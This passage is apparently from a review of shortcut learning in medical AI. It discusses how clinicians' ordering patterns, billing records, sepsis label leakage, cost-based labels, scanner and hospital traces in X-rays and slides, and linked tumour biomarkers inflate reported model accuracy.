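The white blood cell count, which often rises during an infection, shows why. Of patients with a normal count at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived, compared with 91.4% of those with an abnormally high count at 4 p.m. Doctors seldom order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they think the patient is sick. The gap between tests also reflects how sick doctors think the patient is. Survival was 78.9% among patients with a normal count less than a day after their previous one, but 95.3% among those with a high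 count after a gap of at least a year.

Agniel and colleagues deliberately kept their models crude, using one type of test at a time, so the 68% doesn't mean that a full model would rely more on timing than on results. The body's daily rhythms may also explain part of the effect of the time of day. But the experiments show that the timing of orders carries a strong signal, and a flexible model will learn it. Filling in missing results does not remove the signal. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer*, from November 2026, describes a model that fills in missing results before it predicts, and notes that the model still has partial access to the pattern of which tests doctors ordered.

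### Predicting from the bill

Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues tested how well a model could make predictions from clinicians' actions without any measurements of the patient. They used billing records for 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals between 2013 and 2018. These records list tests, drugs and procedures, but contain no test results, vital signs or notes. The researchers trained a neural network on the charges from each patient's first calendar day in hospital and on details such as age, insurance and type of admission. They compared it with published models that used the full records of two hospitals.

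The billing model had an AUC of 0.89 for death in hospital, 0.71 for readmission within 30 days and 0.82 for a long stay. The full-record models reached 0.95, 0.77 and 0.86 for the same outcomes. The billing model had about 100 recorded events per admission, while the full records held more than 200,000 data points per patient.

For predicting death, the billing model is not as close to the benchmark as Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest. Given one patient who died and one who survived, it ranks the pair wrongly about 11% of the time, compared with about 5% for the full-record model. Clinicians' suspicions don't account for all of the billing model's 0.89, since simpler models with only demographic and admission details already captured most of the signal. The two models also used data from different patients and hospitals. The result is most useful as a minimum standard. A model that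 uses full records but predicts no better than the billing model may have learned only what can be inferred from clinicians' actions.

Such a model could also confuse the doctor using it. Suppose a doctor orders a test for a condition with a poor outlook, and the result is normal. The doctor rules the condition out, but the model may still rate the patient as high-risk because the doctor ordered the test.

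### Sepsis before and after the doctor acts

Early treatment saves lives in sepsis, so a warning is most useful before doctors have noticed anything. Epic Systems, an American supplier of electronic health records, released a widely used model that scores hospital patients' risk of sepsis from 0 to 100. *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment* (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024) examined the model's first version on 77,582 stays at the University of Michigan's hospital from 2018 to 2020, 3,766 of which involved sepsis. The model, whose inputs included antibiotics, updated its score every 20 minutes, and the hospital alerted staff when the score reached 6.

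The patient in this timeline is invented, but the sequence is typical. In 85% of the sepsis cases, doctors ordered a relevant test or treatment before the patient met the formal criteria.

| Time | Event | Risk score |
|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | A nurse records fast breathing and a raised heart rate | 3 |
| 10:25 | A doctor suspects sepsis and orders blood cultures and a lactate test | |
| 10:30 | The doctor orders antibiotics | |
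| 10:40 | The model runs again, now with the antibiotics in the record | 9 |
| 11:10 | New results complete the criteria for sepsis | |
| Two days later | The patient is in intensive care | 45 |

The doctor begins to act at 10:25, and the cue enters the model's inputs at 10:30. The score passes the alert threshold at 10:40. A conventional evaluation would count this as an early warning because the patient does not meet the criteria until 11:10, even though the doctor was already acting before the alert.

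Kamran and colleagues gave each stay its highest score up to a cut-off time, and then moved the cut-off.

| Predictions counted | Invented patient's highest score | AUC in the study | Sepsis cases flagged | Flagged patients who had sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Up to discharge | 45 | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Before sepsis criteria | 9 | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Before the first order | 3 | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

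Kamran and colleagues call the problem label leakage. *When Clinical Judgment Becomes a Predictive Shortcut* (Yang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes it from ordinary leakage, because the antibiotic order is already in the record when the model runs at 10:40. A check for information from the future would not flag the order.

An earlier cut-off also leaves the model with less data and a harder task, so the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 does not show how much the model depends on clinicians. To separate these effects, Kamran and colleagues built a simple comparison model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, with no information about orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51, which suggests that over half of the Epic model's decline could have happened without any cue from orders.

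Using the highest score may explain why the AUC fell below 0.5. Patients with sepsis met the criteria after a median of five hours, while patients without it stayed for a median of 86 hours. If the whole stay counted for patients without sepsis, they had many more chances to receive a high score. The AUC is therefore weak evidence that the model ranked patients worse than chance at any given moment, but it is no evidence that the model could find sepsis before doctors did.

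Becker's reported in *Epic's AI sepsis model faces hurdles* that Epic replied that other organisations had studied the same model in different workflows and published evidence of better patient outcomes. Both findings could be true, because an alert might speed up care for a patient whom a doctor already suspects of having sepsis, even if it never identifies one the doctor has missed.

The second version of Epic's sepsis model does much better on a similar test. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, followed 227,091 hospital visits in four American health systems. The AUC ranged from 0.82 to 0.92 before patients met the sepsis criteria, and from 0.80 to 0.90 before the earliest order for antibiotics, lactate or cultures. At Michigan, where Kamran and colleagues had worked, the AUC fell only from 0.82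 to 0.80. Among correctly flagged patients, the median warning came 1.4 to 7.1 hours before clinicians showed signs of recognising sepsis, depending on the site.

The two studies used different definitions of sepsis and slightly different lists of orders, so they don't show exactly how much the model improved. Wong and colleagues also left out 10% to 30% of sepsis cases at each site, because those patients met the criteria within the first hour and had no blood count yet. At a threshold that caught 60% of the remaining cases, only 13% to 26% of flagged patients had sepsis. Even so, the small drop is good evidence that the new model does not depend mainly on recorded orders. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* reports that the model's inputs still include medication and procedures, so the presence of a care-process cue among the inputs does not by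 itself prove that a model relies on it heavily.

Neither study can establish when a doctor first became worried. A doctor may watch a patient more closely for an hour before ordering anything, and the model can receive the extra measurements during that hour. Yang and colleagues recommend repeating the analysis with several markers of recognition, such as the first written suspicion and the first relevant test, and claiming only that the model's prediction came before the marker.

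### When a forecast may use the cue

If the aim is only to forecast, leaving out a clinician's suspicion will usually make a model less accurate. Agniel and colleagues suggest that insurers could use the timing of tests to predict life expectancy or costs. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues suggest that billing models could be useful for staffing and for planning hospital resources.

This defence holds if the cue is already in the record when someone needs the forecast, and if the forecast is not meant to guide the decision that creates the cue. Tonight's troponin orders can help a manager estimate how many heart patients will need beds tomorrow, but they can't help a doctor decide whether to order the test. Some uses fall between these two. For example, a model that ranks patients with suspected sepsis by how urgently they need intensive care can properly use the first blood tests, provided its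 developers measure its accuracy on patients at that stage.

The forecast also depends on clinicians' ordering habits staying the same. If an emergency department begins to test everyone for troponin on arrival, an order no longer indicates that a clinician suspects a problem, and the bed forecast will be wrong even though the patients are no different. Agniel and colleagues warn that a survival model based on such signals might work only at the two hospitals that supplied the data. Anyone who uses the cue for forecasting therefore has to retest the model at each new hospital and whenever ordering policies change.

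### Labels that depend on care

In sepsis, clinicians' decisions help define the label as well as the features. Wong and colleagues used the Sepsis-3 definition, which requires organ dysfunction and a suspected infection. They counted an infection as suspected when a patient had both a body-fluid culture and at least two doses of antibiotics within a set period. A patient whose infection nobody investigated or treated would therefore not count as a sepsis case, however ill they became.

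The time attached to the label can also be a poor stand-in. *Sepsis prediction models are trained on labels that diverge from clinician-recommended treatment* reports a survey of 153 clinicians at three medical centres, who read descriptions based on eight real sepsis cases. On average, they would have started antibiotics 7.0 hours before the patient met the Sepsis-3 definition (95% confidence interval 5.3 to 8.8 hours). By their judgement, a model that raised the alarm exactly at the labelled onset would be seven hours late on average. Because all eight patients had sepsis, the survey did not measure how many other patients the same clinicians would have treated unnecessarily.

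The best-known label proxy in medicine is cost. American health systems run care-management programmes that give patients with complex needs extra nursing support and appointments, and many use commercial algorithms to choose the patients. *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) studied a widely used one. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims to predict a patient's total medical costs for the next year. It did not use race as an input.

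The study covered 6,079 Black and 43,539 White primary-care patients at one academic hospital from 2013 to 2015. The test for bias was whether patients with the same score had the same average outcome regardless of race:

E[*Y* | *R*, Black] = E[*Y* | *R*, White].

Here *R* is the algorithm's score and *Y* is the outcome. The equation nearly held when *Y* was cost, since at the median score Black patients went on to cost $5,147 and White patients $4,995. But it failed when *Y* was illness. At the 97th percentile, above which patients automatically qualified for the programme, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients 3.8. Black patients also had higher blood pressure and more severe diabetes than White patients with the same score.

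Both results follow from a gap in spending. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, the health system spent $1,801 less per year on Black patients, so an accurate prediction of cost understates how ill they are. Everyone in the study had insurance, but Obermeyer and colleagues point to other barriers, including transport, work, mistrust and discrimination. They did not measure how much each contributes.

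To estimate the effect on access, the researchers simulated swapping healthier White patients just above the threshold for sicker Black patients just below it, until the patients being swapped were equally ill. This raised the Black share of patients who qualified automatically from 17.7% to 46.5%. The researchers also trained three models on the same kind of data with different labels, and examined the 3% of patients each model ranked highest.

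| Label | Share of all costs in the top 3% | Share of all active chronic conditions in the top 3% | Black patients in the top 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total cost | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable cost (emergency visits and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the Black share of the group, to 26.7%, but this is still far below the simulated 46.5%. The simulation used the illnesses that patients turned out to have, which are not available when a model makes its prediction, so 46.5% is not a realistic estimate of what a new label would achieve. Clinical judgement had corrected little of the bias. Doctors could consider the score alongside other information, but 19.2% of the patients enrolled were Black, compared with 18.3% in a simulation that picked patients at random within each score band.

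The manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and found that Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. It then worked with the researchers on a label that combined health and cost. In a test on the company's data, this label cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The two groups were still working towards a version for hospitals when the paper appeared, so the 84% does not measure any change in who received help.

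Obermeyer and colleagues conclude that label bias can be fixed by changing the data the algorithm learns from. Kusner and Loftus (2020), in *The long road to fairer algorithms*, argue that developers should also build an explicit causal model of how access to care affects cost, and state their assumptions about whatever they cannot observe. The replacement label, a count of chronic conditions, gives their view some support. Because the count relies on diagnoses, it can miss illnesses in patients who rarely see a doctor. It probably reflects need better than cost does, but it still depends partly on access to care.

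### Models that change later records

Once a hospital acts on a model's predictions, the results enter the records from which the next model learns. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 40% of patients with a certain pattern of blood results would die under ordinary care. A model learns this and flags everyone whose risk is above 30%. Doctors act on 80% of the alerts, and the extra treatment halves the risk. The recorded death rate becomes

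0.8 × 20% + 0.2 × 40% = 24%.

A model retrained on the new records estimates these patients' risk at 24% and stops flagging them. The low estimate is a treatment-effect artefact, created when doctors acted on the first model's flags. If the doctors then stop giving the extra treatment, the death rate goes back to 40%.

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues (2023), in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models in Health Care Settings*, simulated this process with 130,000 intensive-care admissions in New York and Boston. They varied how often clinicians followed the models and how well the resulting treatment worked. With the threshold set to catch 90% of deaths, a mortality model lost between 9% and 39% of its specificity (the share of survivors it correctly leaves unflagged) after a single retraining. A mortality model built after the hospital had started using a kidney-injury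 model lost 8% to 15%. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. A hospital rarely knows in advance where in these ranges it would fall.

Retraining can also help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift*, from July 2026, replayed six years of emergency-department data through a model that predicts hospital admission. Retraining every six months raised the average AUC from 0.875 to 0.893. The simulation included changes in patients and practice, but not doctors changing their decisions because of the model. Together, the two simulations suggest that retraining helps when conditions change for reasons unrelated to the model, and can do damage when the model has changed the outcomes.

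Epic's sepsis models may be a real case. All four health systems in the study by Wong and colleagues used alerts from the first version before they switched to the second, and each adjusted the second version to its own historical records. If those records came from the years of alerts, the new model was trained partly on care that the old one had influenced. The effect could even be the opposite of the one Vaid and colleagues simulated. When an alert prompts a doctor to order cultures and give antibiotics, those actions meet the Sepsis-3 label's requirement for suspected infection, so a false alarm in a patient with organ dysfunction from another cause could be recorded as sepsis. The new model's high AUC would not rule this out, because it is measured against the same labels.

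In Mount Sinai's *What Is the Impact of Predictive AI in the Health Care Setting?*, Vaid recommends that health systems keep track of patients affected by model predictions. Developers could use such a log to identify records to treat with caution, but they could not simply discard those records, because the flagged patients are the ones to whom the old model gave the highest risk scores. A new model trained without them would have few examples of the patients it is most important to identify.

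## Scanners, hospitals and markings in medical images and recordings

Patients who are too unstable to travel to the radiology department have their chest X-rays taken in bed with a portable machine. These patients tend to be sicker than people who walk in for a scan, so any trace of the portable machine in the image may help to predict pneumonia. In laboratory or billing records, information about the care process, such as the hour of a blood test, is a separate entry that a developer can see and leave out, but in an image the traces of the machine are in the same pixels as the disease.

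Acquisition cues are traces of how or where someone made an image or a recording. They predict the label because doctors don't assign patients to hospitals, departments and machines at random. The cue can be the scanner, the marker a radiographer puts in the corner of the image, a device such as a chest drain, or the colour of a laboratory's stain. A dermatologist would also create a cue by circling only the worrying moles in surgical ink, or laying a ruler beside only those moles, before photographing them.

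### Hospitals and machines in X-rays

Zech and colleagues used 158,323 chest X-rays from three American institutions, and their pneumonia model did much better across two pooled hospital systems than within either one. At Mount Sinai in New York, 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, compared with 1.2% at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and 1.0% at a network in Indiana. Part of this gap came from the patients, since most of the Mount Sinai images were portable scans of inpatients and all the Indiana ones were of outpatients. The labelling also contributed, because the software that read Mount Sinai's radiology reports counted pneumonia even when the radiologist had only raised it as a possibility.

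Ranking the Mount Sinai and NIH images by hospital alone gave an AUC of 0.861 for pneumonia. The network trained on both hospitals reached 0.931 on new images from them but only 0.815 on images from Indiana. Training on both hospitals did not obviously make the network worse, since networks trained at just one of them scored 0.756 and 0.725 in Indiana. The Indiana figures are imprecise because there were only 39 pneumonia cases there, but the results suggest that the main harm was a false expectation of how well the network would perform elsewhere.

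In a second experiment, Zech and colleagues varied how strongly the hospital predicted pneumonia. They drew sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital, and kept the overall pneumonia rate at 5% while changing the rate at each hospital.

| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai and at NIH | AUC on new images from both | AUC in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% and 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% and 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
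| 9.9% and 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 1% and 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% and 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the disease, the better the network performed on images from the hospitals it was trained on, and the lower its AUC was on images from Indiana. This suggests that a network given an easy cue can also learn less about lungs, though the confidence intervals for Indiana overlap.

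A separate network correctly identified the hospital for more than 99.9% of the Mount Sinai and NIH images. It relied heavily on the metal token that radiographers place beside the patient to mark left or right. Cropping out the token would not have solved the problem, because when Zech and colleagues divided NIH images into 49 regions, an average of 36 were each enough to identify the hospital with at least 95% certainty. They suspect the cause is subtle differences in how hospitals take, process and compress images.

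These cues also occur within a single hospital. At Mount Sinai, the inpatient wards and the emergency department used portable scanners from different manufacturers, and the archive stored the emergency images in inverted colours. A network told the two departments apart without error, and pneumonia was more common on the wards (41.1% against 32.8%). Zech and colleagues noticed the inverted colours only when they went through the images by hand.

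### Hip fractures after matching

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, asked how accurate a model would remain without such cues. They collected 23,602 hip X-rays from Mount Sinai, 3% of which showed a fracture, and tried to predict the fracture, five facts about the patient and 14 about how the hospital handled the scan.

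The X-ray predicted all of them better than chance, with an AUC of 1.00 for the scanner model and 0.79 for whether the doctor had marked the order as a priority. One of the hospital variables was how long a radiologist would later take to interpret the image. The hip bone itself does not determine this, but urgent patients go to particular departments with particular machines, and radiologists read their images sooner.

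A model using the image predicted fractures with an AUC of 0.78, while one using only the hospital variables known when the scan was taken reached 0.89. Badgeley and colleagues then changed the test set by matching each of its 207 fracture images with the most similar image without a fracture, first by age and sex and then by longer lists of variables. Matching distributes the chosen variables about equally between the two groups, so a model can no longer use them as cues.

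| How the images without fractures were chosen | AUC of the image model |
|---|---|
| At random | 0.77 |
| Matched on age and sex | 0.76 |
| Matched also on body mass index, pain and a recent fall | 0.67 |
| Matched also on hospital variables | 0.52 |

After full matching, the model could no longer detect fractures (95% confidence interval 0.46 to 0.58). Matching only on age and sex, which a careful developer might try first, had revealed almost none of this problem.

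The collapse is partly due to how Badgeley and colleagues built the model. To train many models quickly, they shrank each X-ray to 299 by 299 pixels and summarised it in ten numbers that captured as much of the variation between images as possible. The scanner was the main source of that variation and the best predictor of eight of the ten numbers. Such a summary keeps information about the scanner but may well lose the thin line of a fracture. The training set also contained only 572 images with fractures.

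Badgeley and colleagues repeated the matching on predictions from an earlier model by Gale and colleagues in Adelaide, and its AUC was 0.99 both before and after. The Adelaide model had about twice as many training images as theirs, all from emergency patients, with a fracture rate of 12%. One network located the hip joint and a second examined it at 1,024 by 1,024 pixels, without the edges of the film, where markers usually are. The Adelaide data had fewer variables to match on, which made the test less strict, but the comparison still shows that matching does not ruin a model that detects the disease itself.

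A model that relies on such cues can also mislead a doctor who uses it as a second opinion. A doctor who already knows that the patient is 80 and has just fallen may treat the model's score as separate evidence when it partly reflects those same facts. Badgeley and colleagues simulated this by combining the image score with the patient variables as if they were independent. The AUC was 0.84, compared with 0.86 for a model that learned from both together. The loss was small and would be hard to notice, because the combined score still did better than the patient variables alone, which gave 0.79.

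### Markers and posture in COVID-19 X-rays

At Mount Sinai, each department had patients with and without pneumonia, so the cue was imperfect. In the first months of the COVID-19 pandemic, many developers took all their infected patients from one archive and all their uninfected patients from another, so the archive perfectly predicted infection in their training sets.

In *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020) rebuilt such a dataset from 408 X-rays of COVID-19 patients, gathered from figures in scientific papers and other online sources, and 112,120 NIH images from before the pandemic. Networks trained on it did well on held-out images but lost half their predictive performance on X-rays from Valencia, Spain. DeGrave and colleagues ruled out several other explanations. Simpler networks failed in the same way, and the original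 networks still failed when the Spanish test included only patients whose X-rays a radiologist had judged to show signs of COVID-19.

To find the cues, they used methods that highlight influential parts of an image, then edited the images to check. They swapped the left-right markers between X-rays of an infected and an uninfected patient. The predicted log odds of COVID-19 rose by 13.85 for the uninfected patient, which multiplies the odds by about a million, and fell by 5.63 for the infected one. In another image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where shoulders tended to be in the COVID-19 archive, and the log odds rose by 6.57. Swapping or moving random patches of the same size had much smaller effects. These are single examples, but they show that the markers and the posture influenced the output. The networks had also learned something about disease, since some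 of the highlighted areas were in the lungs.

Matching can't repair a dataset like this one, because no infected patient comes from the same archive as an uninfected one. Methods that train a network to ignore an image's source also fail. Each archive contains only one label, so the network would have to ignore the differences between infected and uninfected patients as well.

Collecting both groups from one region helped less than DeGrave and colleagues expected. They trained new networks on the Valencia images, where the infected patients came from several hospitals and the uninfected ones from a single hospital in earlier years. These networks also did well on images from the same source and poorly on images from elsewhere. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* (2023) reports a more favourable result for three collections curated by medical professionals.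 Networks that respond only to an image's sharpness or contrast could not separate infected from uninfected patients in these collections, though they could in COVIDx, an early open collection made by computer scientists. This rules out sharpness and contrast as cues in the three curated collections, but not other cues, such as markers and posture.

External validation can miss a cue that different archives share. DeGrave and colleagues found the difference in shoulder position in both their datasets. Networks could also recognise a patient's sex, and whether the X-ray beam had entered from the front or the back, in either dataset. Some of the performance that remained in Valencia may therefore also have come from shortcuts. Zech and colleagues had raised the same concern about chest drains, which accompany collapsed lungs wherever doctors treat them.

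### Recordings from people who already had symptoms

The way a study recruits people can create a cue even when everyone uses the same equipment. During the pandemic, many researchers reported that AI could detect COVID-19 from recordings of a cough or voice, which would have let anyone with a phone test themselves. Coppock, Nicholson and colleagues (2022) tested the idea for the British government in *Audio-based AI classifiers show no evidence of improved COVID-19 screening*, using recordings from 67,842 people, 23,514 of whom had a positive laboratory test.

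The best model predicted infection from a recording of a spoken sentence, with an AUC of 0.846. But most of the participants from the national testing programme had taken a test because they had symptoms. Enrolment therefore depended on both infection and symptoms, which made the two more strongly correlated than in the general population. Coppock and colleagues estimated the correlation at 0.66 under this kind of recruitment, compared with 0.15 in a random sample of a population where 2% are infected.

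A simple calculation shows how far symptoms alone could carry a model. If a model recognises only whether a person has symptoms, then

AUC = 0.5 + (share of infected people with symptoms − share of uninfected people with symptoms) / 2.

If 90% of infected participants and 20% of uninfected participants had symptoms, a classifier that detected only symptoms would have an AUC of 0.85. These shares are invented, but they give roughly the study's correlation between symptoms and infection. To imitate the general population, Coppock and colleagues built a test set in which 65% of infected and 20% of uninfected people had symptoms, and the same classifier would have an AUC of about 0.73 on it. In a third test set, they matched infected and uninfected people on age, gender and symptoms, so the classifier would do no better than chance.

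| Test set | Model that detects only symptoms | Actual audio model |
|---|---|---|
| People as recruited | 0.85 | 0.846 |
| Like the general population | 0.73 | 0.733 |
| Matched on age, gender and symptoms | 0.50 | 0.619 |

The audio model behaved much like a symptom detector before the matching, and afterwards it kept a little accuracy that reported symptoms could not explain. That remaining accuracy could come from a real sound of COVID-19, from symptoms that people did not report, or from differences in where they made their recordings. In one exploratory analysis, Coppock and colleagues used a deliberately limited classifier, meant to pick up only confounding, and removed the people it classified correctly. The audio model's performance then fell almost to chance. This is weak evidence against a real signal, because removing the cases that one classifier gets right tends to lower another's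 score, whatever the reason the first got them right.

Symptoms are an unusual cue because COVID-19 does cause coughs, so some of the association holds in any population. A model that detects symptoms from audio still adds little, since people can report them. In the test set that resembled the general population, a model that used age, gender and answers to a symptom questionnaire had an AUC of 0.757, slightly better than the audio model. Combining the questionnaire with audio raised the AUC to 0.787. On recordings from another research group, the gap was wider, with AUCs of 0.81 for the questionnaire and 0.68 and 0.66 for the audio models.

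### Hospital signatures in tissue slides

Pathologists diagnose most cancers by looking at a thin slice of tumour stained pink and purple. Many research groups now train networks on scans of these slides to predict biomarkers, molecular features such as gene mutations that help doctors choose a treatment. Much of this work uses The Cancer Genome Atlas, a public archive to which many hospitals sent tissue.

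Howard, Dolezal and colleagues (2021), in *The impact of site-specific digital histology signatures on deep learning model accuracy*, showed that a network could identify which hospital a histology slide came from, with an average AUC between 0.964 and 0.998 across six cancers. Hospitals preserve tissue differently, stain it for different lengths of time and use different scanners. Their patients also differ, but that explains much less, since a network given patients' clinical details instead of slides had an average AUC of only 0.623.

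The usual remedy is to adjust the colours of all slides to a common standard, but differences in texture remain. Adjusting the colours lowered the AUC for recognising the hospital, though it stayed above 0.85 with every method. In a simulation with slides from a single hospital, Howard and colleagues gave 23 of 69 slides an artificial stain. A network picked out the 23 perfectly, and even the most effective correction lowered the AUC only to 0.934.

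Howard and colleagues trained networks to predict 58 features of patients and tumours, dividing the patients in two ways to see how much these signatures inflate published results. The standard way splits patients into three groups at random, trains on two and tests on the third, so each hospital supplies both training and test cases. The other way keeps all of a hospital's patients in one group, and an optimisation program assigns hospitals to groups so that each group has a similar share of patients with the feature.

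Of the 56 features that networks could predict in the standard test, 51 became harder to predict when the hospitals were kept apart, and 20 were no longer detectable. AUC fell by an average of 0.069 across all 58 features. Predictions of features that pathologists can see, such as tumour grade, mostly remained accurate, but predictions of genetic ancestry did not. In breast cancer, the AUC for ancestry fell from 0.798 to 0.507, probably because hospitals serve different communities and the network had been recognising the hospital. When trained in the standard way, the network also misclassified more tissue from patients of European ancestry as African at the University of Chicago, where most patients were of African ancestry. That comparison included only three patients of European ancestry, so it illustrates the mechanism but is a poor measure of its size.

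Some of the 20 features may have been lost because there were too few cases, since several of the mutations were rare. Keeping hospitals separate can also hide a true biological pattern found at only one of them. Performance did not fall substantially for two biomarkers in bowel cancer, mutations in the BRAF gene and a defect called microsatellite instability. Howard and colleagues took this as a sign that the networks were detecting something real in the tissue.

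### A shortcut inside the tumour

The networks may have been detecting something real other than the labelled biomarker. Muhammad Dawood, Fayyaz Minhas and colleagues investigated this in a study published in March 2026. It covered 8,221 patients with breast, bowel, lung or womb cancer, according to The Pathologist's *Are AI Models Cheating in Biomarker Predictions?* (2026).

Microsatellites, short stretches of repeated DNA, become unstable when a cell can't repair copying errors. *H&E-based MSI/MMR testing with AI in colorectal cancer* reports this fault in 10% to 20% of bowel cancers. Tumours with unstable microsatellites often have a BRAF mutation, while other bowel tumours rarely do, so a network trained to find BRAF mutations can score well by recognising the instability. In the University of Warwick's *AI cancer tools risk “shortcut learning” rather than detecting true biology*, study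 co-author Kim Branson compared this to "predicting rain by looking at umbrellas".

Take 1,000 bowel cancers, with invented numbers. Of 150 unstable tumours, 60 have a BRAF mutation, and so do 34 of the 850 stable ones. A model that recognises instability perfectly but has learned nothing about BRAF gives the 150 unstable tumours a higher score. By the same formula as for symptoms, its AUC for BRAF is

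0.5 + (60/94 − 90/906) / 2 = 0.77.

Within each group of tumours, the AUC is 0.50. The model flags 90 patients who have no BRAF mutation and misses 34 of the 94 who have one. These errors matter because doctors treat unstable tumours with immunotherapy and BRAF mutations with drugs that block the mutated protein and related signals.

This proxy artefact is biological. The two features occur together in the tumour itself, so neither colour correction nor a better scanner would separate them. Keeping the training and test hospitals separate doesn't help either, because the features also occur together in tumours at other hospitals. The two studies are therefore compatible. Howard and colleagues showed that the prediction of BRAF did not depend on recognising the hospital, but their test could not show whether it depended on instability.

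Dawood and colleagues instead used stratified tests, first identifying which biomarkers tended to occur together or exclude each other in each patient collection. They then measured a model's AUC separately within groups of patients who had the same value of a linked biomarker, the same tumour grade (how abnormal the cells look) or a similar number of mutations. According to Nature Biomedical Engineering's *Peer Review File*, AUCs for BRAF fell substantially within groups defined by instability, as did AUCs for instability within groups defined by BRAF.

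Grade was another strong cue. Pathologists already record it, and for some biomarkers, predictions from grade alone had accuracy scores of about 75%, compared with just over 80% for the AI models.

Links between biomarkers and grade can also vary between collections. TP53 mutations were more frequent in high-grade womb cancers in The Cancer Genome Atlas, but less frequent in those in a second collection. Among high-grade tumours, a TP53 model had an AUC of 0.70 in the first collection and 0.36 in the second. Dawood and colleagues attribute the drop to this reversal, but it can't be the whole explanation, because a model that used only the grade would have an AUC near 0.5 among tumours of the same grade. Probably some further cue had also reversed, or there were too few patients for a reliable figure.

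### What the reviewers objected to

In the published peer reviews, one reviewer asked whether the problem was specific to the two kinds of model in the study, since other groups had reported robust results. In response, Dawood and colleagues added TITAN, a foundation model trained on 330,000 slides and their pathology reports. A foundation model is a large network trained on a broad collection of images, which developers then adapt to particular tasks. The team used TITAN's description of each slide to train one set of models that each predicted a single biomarker and another set that predicted all the biomarkers together.

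The same pattern appeared for TP53 in womb cancer. The single-biomarker model's AUC was 0.83 overall and 0.77 among high-grade tumours in the first collection, and 0.61 and 0.53 in the second. A model that predicted all the biomarkers together had AUCs of 0.86 and 0.77 in the first collection, and 0.74 and 0.60 in the second. The joint model lost less accuracy in new patients, so the choice of method matters, but it was still less accurate within the high-grade group.

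Another reviewer suspected that the results reflected differences between groups of patients. Dawood and colleagues responded by showing that breast-cancer patients with and without each biomarker were similar in age and sex, and by repeating the analysis in 717 White patients. Among these patients, a model for oestrogen receptors, which affect whether hormone treatment works, had an AUC of 0.85 overall but 0.66 for the lowest-grade tumours, so race, at least, does not explain the fall.

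The same reviewer asked whether the models simply had too few examples of each combination of mutations. The researchers agreed in their reply that models would need a much wider range of combinations than current collections contain to learn to separate linked biomarkers. They also described models trained separately within each grade, whose AUC for TP53 in breast cancer was about 0.73, compared with 0.84 for all grades together. These models were trained on fewer patients, which could explain some of the difference.

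The exchange does not resolve another problem, which is that a TP53 mutation may itself make a tumour look more aggressive and so raise its grade. If it does, comparing only tumours of the same grade removes part of the mutation's real effect on the tissue, and the AUC would fall even for a model that uses no shortcut. The stratified tests are more convincing for BRAF and instability, because doctors need to tell those two apart whatever the biological link between them.

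One reviewer asked why an oncologist would accept a 90% accurate prediction when a standard laboratory test is available. Dawood and colleagues agree that current models should not replace such tests, but think the models could be useful for choosing which patients to test first, in research and where tissue is scarce. After the revision, only the most favourable of the three reviewers sent a second report, so the file does not show whether the replies persuaded the other two.

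### Foundation models and recent practice

The results with TITAN make sense given how developers use foundation models. The large network learns to describe general features of slides, including grade and texture, without being trained to predict a particular biomarker. A developer then trains a much smaller model to connect those descriptions to a label. If grade is correlated with TP53 status in the labelled patients, the small model can still use grade to predict it, however many slides the large network has learned from. Dawood and colleagues did not test whether TITAN's descriptions also identify the hospital, so their results apply only to biological cues.

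The review *Artificial Intelligence for Molecular Biomarker Identification in Gastrointestinal and Hepatobiliary Cancers*, which covers 110 studies up to March 2026, concludes that AI can extract molecular information from routine slides. Another 2026 review, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Prediction of Molecular Alterations in Colorectal Cancer*, calls performance on new data "the central barrier" and lists staining, scanners and image compression among the causes. These conclusions are compatible, because a slide can carry information about a tumour's grade and its unstable DNA without showing whether BRAF is mutated.

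Recent direct evidence in radiology concerns ordinary networks more than foundation models. Kina and Petersen's 2026 experiment with chest drains shows that standard training still produces these shortcuts. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* (2025) warns that such shortcuts are not limited to COVID-19 or to particular network designs, and that adding data does not necessarily help. The pipeline checks large collections of X-rays before training and flags images for a person to review.

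## Wording, backgrounds and processing traces in text, photographs, laboratory data and test questions

Online workers paid to write a false sentence about a photograph often use words such as "no" or "nobody". A model trained on their sentences can learn to rely on these words instead of the meaning, much as a pneumonia model can rely on the marker in the corner of an X-ray. Writers, collectors, software and examiners, as well as hospitals, leave traces in data that can reveal a label.

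Researchers often look for such traces with a partial-input test. They withhold the evidence a task is supposed to need, such as the picture a question is about, and measure how well a model does without it. If the model clearly beats guessing, either the remaining input contains cues or the model had already learned some of the answers.

### Sentences written to order

In natural language inference, a model is given one sentence, the premise, and has to classify another, the hypothesis, as definitely true (entailment), possibly true (neutral) or definitely false (contradiction). Online workers wrote the hypotheses in SNLI, a large dataset for this task. Each worker saw a photo caption and wrote one sentence of each kind.

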